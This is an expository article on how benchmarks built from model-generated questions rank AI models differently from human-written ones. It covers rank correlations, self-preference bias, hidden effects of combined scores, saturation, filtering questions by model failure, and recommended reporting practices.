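In *Synthetic Multimodal Question Generation*, Wu, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write 1,024 questions about text, tables and images from Wikipedia. They compared 300 of these with 300 questions from MMQA, an older benchmark that crowdworkers built from the same material using templates. Both samples had equal numbers of questions that ask for a fact from one source and questions that link several facts. Eight systems answered the questions in both samples, and GPT-4 Turbo scored the answers.

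| Answerer | Crowdsourced | GPT-4 Turbo-written | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.4 | 97.4 | +1.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93.0 | 92.9 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 87.3 | 86.9 | −0.4 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 80.7 | 89.6 | +8.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 73.9 | 75.9 | +2.0 |
| Qwen-Chat | 65.7 | 78.5 | +12.8 |
| Vicuna and LLaVA, 13B | 61.0 | 75.0 | +14.0 |
| Vicuna and LLaVA, 7B | 55.0 | 68.0 | +13.0 |

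Only two of the 28 pairs of systems changed order, so τ is 0.86. But the systems differ so much in ability that almost any reasonable test would put most pairs in the right order. The two pairs that switched were not especially close. On the crowdsourced questions, Claude 3 Sonnet led Gemini by 6.6 points and Claude 3 Haiku led Qwen-Chat by 8.2. On the generated questions, Sonnet trailed Gemini by 2.7 points and Haiku trailed Qwen-Chat by 2.6.

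The crowdsourced set is also an imperfect standard, since crowdworkers judged 80.0% of its sampled answers correct, compared with 92.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's. Even after Wu and colleagues replaced the unclear and unanswerable questions with ones they had checked by hand, the crowdsourced questions remained harder. They suspect the generator produces the most obvious questions, while crowdworkers try to write something new.

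The study also reports a τ of 0.87 for search methods that find the sources needed to answer a question. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because the six entries in the ranking are three methods, each scored on its top five and top ten results. A method can't find less in its top ten than in its top five, so three of the 15 pairs of entries had to agree.

### Comparing settings and comparing models

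A generated test can rank different settings of one system well and still rank different models badly. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) studies text-only retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to a language model. For each of four collections, the researchers compared about 100 questions from people with 100 that GPT-4o wrote. Two of the collections are documentation from the software company Pega, with questions that real users had asked.

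One experiment compared systems that used the same model to answer questions and differed only in how many passages they retrieved and whether they discarded weak matches. The systems ranked mostly the same on human-written and generated questions. The average rank correlation (τ) was 0.84 when answers were scored with BLEU, which measures overlapping wording.

In the other experiment, the researchers kept the search settings the same and compared up to five answering models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. This time the rankings often disagreed, and τ was negative for some collections and measures.

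van Elburg and colleagues suggest that differences in style caused the disagreement. Systems built on the same model write similar answers, whereas different models write differently, so their scores depend more on what kind of answer a question invites. GPT-4o's questions were also simpler and more specific than most of the human-written ones, and may have suited GPT-4o itself. The reference answers can't be the only cause, because the rankings also disagreed on measures that don't use them.

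Another possible reason is that the search settings were easier to rank than different models, which have no obvious order. Systems with more passages generally did better, and most questions will show that.

The evidence is limited. Four systems form only six pairs, so a single disagreement lowers τ from 1 to 0.67, and the researchers ran no significance tests. Still, the less successful experiment compared different models, as most visual benchmarks do.

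The first experiment also failed clearly on one measure, whether the search had ranked useful passages highly, where the average τ was only 0.08. A single passage was usually enough to answer a generated question, so the generated questions hid a real difference between the systems. On most of the human-written sets, the system limited to one passage did consistently worse.

### Rankings from several question writers

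Zheng and colleagues compared tests by several generators on a much larger scale. They took four existing benchmarks, covering computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs, and condensed them into outlines of topics and terms. Six models then each wrote a test for each of nine versions of these subjects, and two more models wrote tests for one version. Ten to twelve models answered the tests. Of the 16,669 questions, 14,893 passed the quality checks.

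The researchers compared the ranking from each test with a reference ranking, and agreement varied sharply between versions. The comparison doesn't settle whether generated tests rank models as human-written ones do, because the paper describes the reference as coming either from the original benchmarks or from the results on the generated tests. In the second case, high agreement would show only that the generated tests agree with one another.

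Many of the questions did a poor job of separating stronger models from weaker ones. Average discrimination ranged from 0.19 to 0.30 across generators. Between 7% and 12% of each generator's questions had negative discrimination, meaning that weaker models did better on them than stronger ones. A generator's own ability was also a poor predictor of the quality of its tests, with a correlation of only about 0.37.

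Generators with a larger share of questions that failed the checks tended to have less discriminating questions among the rest, with a correlation of about −0.62 between that share and the average discrimination of the remaining questions. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that many tests look hard because their questions are ambiguous or faulty.

The correlation is based on only six generators and depends heavily on GPT-5 mini, which had both the lowest rejection rate (3.5%) and the highest discrimination (0.30). Among the other five, the correlation is only about −0.15. The researchers also calculated discrimination after the checks had removed the invalid questions, so the correlation doesn't measure how invalid questions affect a ranking.

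Four of the nine versions came from benchmarks with images. For two of these, the generators were told to write questions that refer to visual material, and for the other two they wrote ordinary text questions. The visual instructions changed the average difficulty and discrimination of the medical tests more than those of the mathematics tests. About 12% of the questions written with these instructions failed the checks, compared with 7% to 9% of the other questions.

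These results provide little evidence about how well generated questions rank VLMs, because the published prompts for the answerers contain the question and its options but no image. Some of the answerers, such as Llama 3.3 70B, can't process images.

A ranking could also depend on which model family wrote the questions. On the English computer science tests, GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on their own family's questions than on other families' questions, while Claude scored 9.1 points lower on its own. Whatever its cause, a 2.6-point difference can matter when models are close. On questions from other families, GPT models scored 91.0%, DeepSeek 90.8% and Qwen3 89.5%, so the gaps between them were all smaller than 2.6 points.

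### When the leading model changes

Gill and colleagues recreated the reading benchmarks CondaQA and DROP and compared how five models ranked on the original and recreated versions. On the human-written CondaQA questions, Llama 3.3 had the highest accuracy and GPT-4o the lowest. On the recreated questions, GPT-4o was first and Llama 3.3 third. Six of the ten pairs of models switched order, giving a τ of −0.2. On DROP, the models ranked in the same order on both versions, so τ was 1.

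One likely reason is that the models were closer together on CondaQA, where their scores on the human-written questions spanned 11 points, compared with 24 on DROP. The recreated CondaQA set is also very small, and GPT-4o's lead over Llama there amounts to about two questions. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated benchmarks can't reliably replace human-written ones even for comparing models. That is a sensible warning for closely matched models, but chance alone could have produced much of the change in ranking.

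Chance is a much less likely explanation for the PolyChartQA results. GPT-4.1 came last of the three leading models on the student's questions, 9 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash, but first on its own questions, almost 6 points ahead of Gemini. Human marking gave the same order on the student's questions, with 70.5% for Gemini, 65.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 61.1% for GPT-4.1.

Kendall's τ between the two rankings is 0.83, calculated from the scores that Efat and colleagues report for all nine models. Only three of the 36 pairs of models change order, two of them because GPT-4.1 overtakes Gemini and Claude. Wu and colleagues count anything above 0.8 as strong agreement, so by that standard the rankings agree strongly, even though a different model comes first in each.

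Without GPT-4.1 in the ranking, τ rises to 0.93. Only Gemma and ChartGemma still switch places, and they are less than 3 points apart on both sets. GPT-4.1's questions therefore seem adequate for ranking the other eight models, but not for comparing any of them with GPT-4.1.

### What a combined score hides

Benchmarks often report one score for all their questions. If *h* is a model's accuracy on the human-written questions, *g* its accuracy on the generated ones, and *w* the generated share, the combined score is:

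(1 − w) × h + w × g

In PolyChartQA, 2,175 of the 2,694 questions are generated, so *w* is about 0.81. For GPT-4.1, the combined score is:

0.193 × 59.0 + 0.807 × 86.0 ≈ 80.8%

This is almost 22 points above its accuracy on the human-written questions. Efat and colleagues report the two sets separately, but a leaderboard with only the combined score would hide the gap and put GPT-4.1 first. The table shows how the scores of the three leading models would change with the share of generated questions.

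| Answerer | None generated | Half generated | 81% generated | All generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.0% | 72.5% | 80.8% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.0% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 80.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.7% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 74.9% |

GPT-4.1 overtakes Claude once generated questions make up about 38% of the benchmark, and it overtakes Gemini at about 61%. The actual share of 81% reflects how many questions one student could write and how many of GPT-4.1's drafts passed checking, not a judgment that generated questions deserve four times the weight of human-written ones.

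Changing the mix of generated and human-written questions can also create false trends. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are generated, and a later edition adds more until they make up 81%. GPT-4.1's score would rise by 8.3 points and Claude's by 2.8, although neither model had changed. Anyone comparing the two editions could mistake these increases for progress.

### Early saturation

Easy questions leave less room for improvement. GPT-4.1 missed 41% of PolyChartQA's human-written questions and 14% of the questions it generated itself. A successor that made half as many errors on each set would gain 20.5 points on the human-written questions, but only 7 on the generated ones and 9.6 overall. With a combined score of about 90%, it would appear to have nearly mastered these charts, even though it would still miss a fifth of the human-written questions.

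Differences between models can also shrink on generated questions. Wu and colleagues found a gap of 41 points between the best and worst systems on the crowdsourced questions and 29 on the generated ones. Gill and colleagues found that the gap fell from 11 to 8 points on CondaQA and from 24 to 16 on DROP.

Easier questions narrow the gap between models only when the weak models can answer them. In PolyChartQA, where the weakest models gained little or nothing, the gap between best and worst grew from 60 points to 81. Easier questions can also make weak models easier to compare by spreading out their scores. LLaVA, Llama, ChartGemma and Gemma scored between 12% and 21% on the student's questions, but between 12% and 28% on GPT-4.1's.

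Wrong reference answers matter more when models score near the top of the scale. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model would score about 97%, and a small lead at this level could come from matching the wrong answers.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

Benchmark builders who want to avoid saturation often discard the questions that current models can answer. Scores on the remaining questions then understate what models can do, whether people or models wrote them.

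An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, and they share six of their ten errors. The benchmark's builders keep only the ten questions that Model A got wrong. Model B answers four of these correctly and scores 40%, while Model A, if it repeats its answers, scores zero. Both models now look weak, and they appear to be 40 points apart even though they were equally accurate on the original 100 questions. A successor to Model A that answered five of the ten correctly would appear to have improved by 50 points, but on the original 100 it could have improved by at most five.

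*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of this kind of selection. It contains 2,876 human-written questions about images, with tasks meant to be easy for people, such as counting objects or following a line. Each question had to be clear, have a single answer visible in the image, be impossible to answer from the text alone, and be answered correctly by three people. The builders then removed the questions that models could already solve.

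GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 65.6%, even though a question counted as solved if any of three attempts was right. On counting questions, no model scored above 27.5%. Su and colleagues warn that these scores apply to the questions they kept and don't estimate how often models make mistakes in everyday use.

The same model, GPT-6 Astra, did far better on another new benchmark of tasks that people find easy, correctly answering 96.8% of the 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam* on a single attempt (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The two benchmarks cover different skills, and 42% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* involve no image. But seen separately, the two scores would give readers very different ideas of how reliable the model is.

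Humanity's First Exam also selected questions by failure, but its rule was much weaker. Five models made four attempts at each original question, and one error in the 20 attempts was enough to keep it. Even if every model had a 95% chance of answering correctly each time, the question would qualify with a probability of:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Many of the questions may therefore have been fairly easy for models from the start. Also, 16 of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested came out after data collection ended, so the selection hadn't targeted them directly.

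When the best models score 96% to 98%, it is hard to tell from single attempts which is better. Kelly and colleagues get more information from the same questions by grouping them into sets of four close variants and passing a model on a set only if it answers every variant correctly four times. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on this stricter score. Much of the wider gap results from the scoring rule, since one error in 16 answers fails the whole set, but the stricter score still measures something users care about.

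Choosing questions that models fail also tends to keep questions with wrong reference answers. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert questions chosen to defeat the leading models of its time, seems to have this problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 text-only physics questions from the exam, 16 of which had a reference answer that was wrong or physically impossible. A perfect physicist would score only about 84% on those 99.

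Such filters can also widen the gap between human-written and generated questions. This may have happened on DROP, where only the human writers had to produce questions that an older model got wrong.

### Reporting practices

Benchmark builders can avoid most of these errors by reporting more than one number. The simplest step is to score human-written and generated questions separately, state how many there are of each, and break both groups down by question type. A combined score can still be useful if its weights stay the same between editions and don't depend on how many questions of each kind the builders collected.

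When a benchmark's questions come from several models, its builders can leave out a model's own questions when comparing it with others. To compare GPT-4.1 with Gemini, for instance, they would use only questions from models made by developers other than OpenAI and Google. They should also report how certain the ranking is. One way is to draw thousands of random samples of the questions, with repeats allowed, and count how often each model scores higher. A model that leads in only 60% of the samples hasn't clearly won.

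A benchmark also needs a human-written anchor set about the same images and skills, because generators can agree with each other without agreeing with people. The margin of error on a model's accuracy is up to about 10 points with 100 questions and about 4 with 500. At the 20 minutes per question that ChartMuseum's writers needed, 500 questions would take about 170 hours, which is a lot of work but far less than writing tens of thousands of questions by hand.

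An anchor set also makes scores comparable over time. Suppose an old model scores 70% on last year's edition and 78% on this year's, and a new model scores 85% on this year's. The new model seems to have gained 15 points, but 8 of them come from easier questions. Benchmark builders can make this correction only while they can still run the old model. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which helped select the variants for Humanity's First Exam, was no longer available when Kelly and colleagues ran their final tests. A fixed set of human-written questions avoids this problem if most of it stays private. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions to keep the rest out of training data.

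Evaluations should report blind accuracy (accuracy without the images) next to each score, again separately for human-written and generated questions. If one model leads another by five points both with and without the images, its lead is not evidence of better vision. Multiple-choice benchmarks also need the stricter blind test with a trained model.

A human baseline can rule out faulty questions as the main cause of low scores. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 visual questions, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%.

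Builders should report human accuracy before and after they select questions. In Humanity's First Exam, people answered 80.3% of the 315 candidate questions correctly, but 90.8% of the 136 in the final benchmark. The builders had dropped every candidate that fewer than three of four people solved.

Benchmark builders who select questions that models get wrong should name the models they used, mark those models' scores, and state how many questions each filter removed. They can also set aside a random sample of valid questions before testing any models on them. They could then use the sample to estimate how well models do on the task in general, and the selected questions to find where models still fail.
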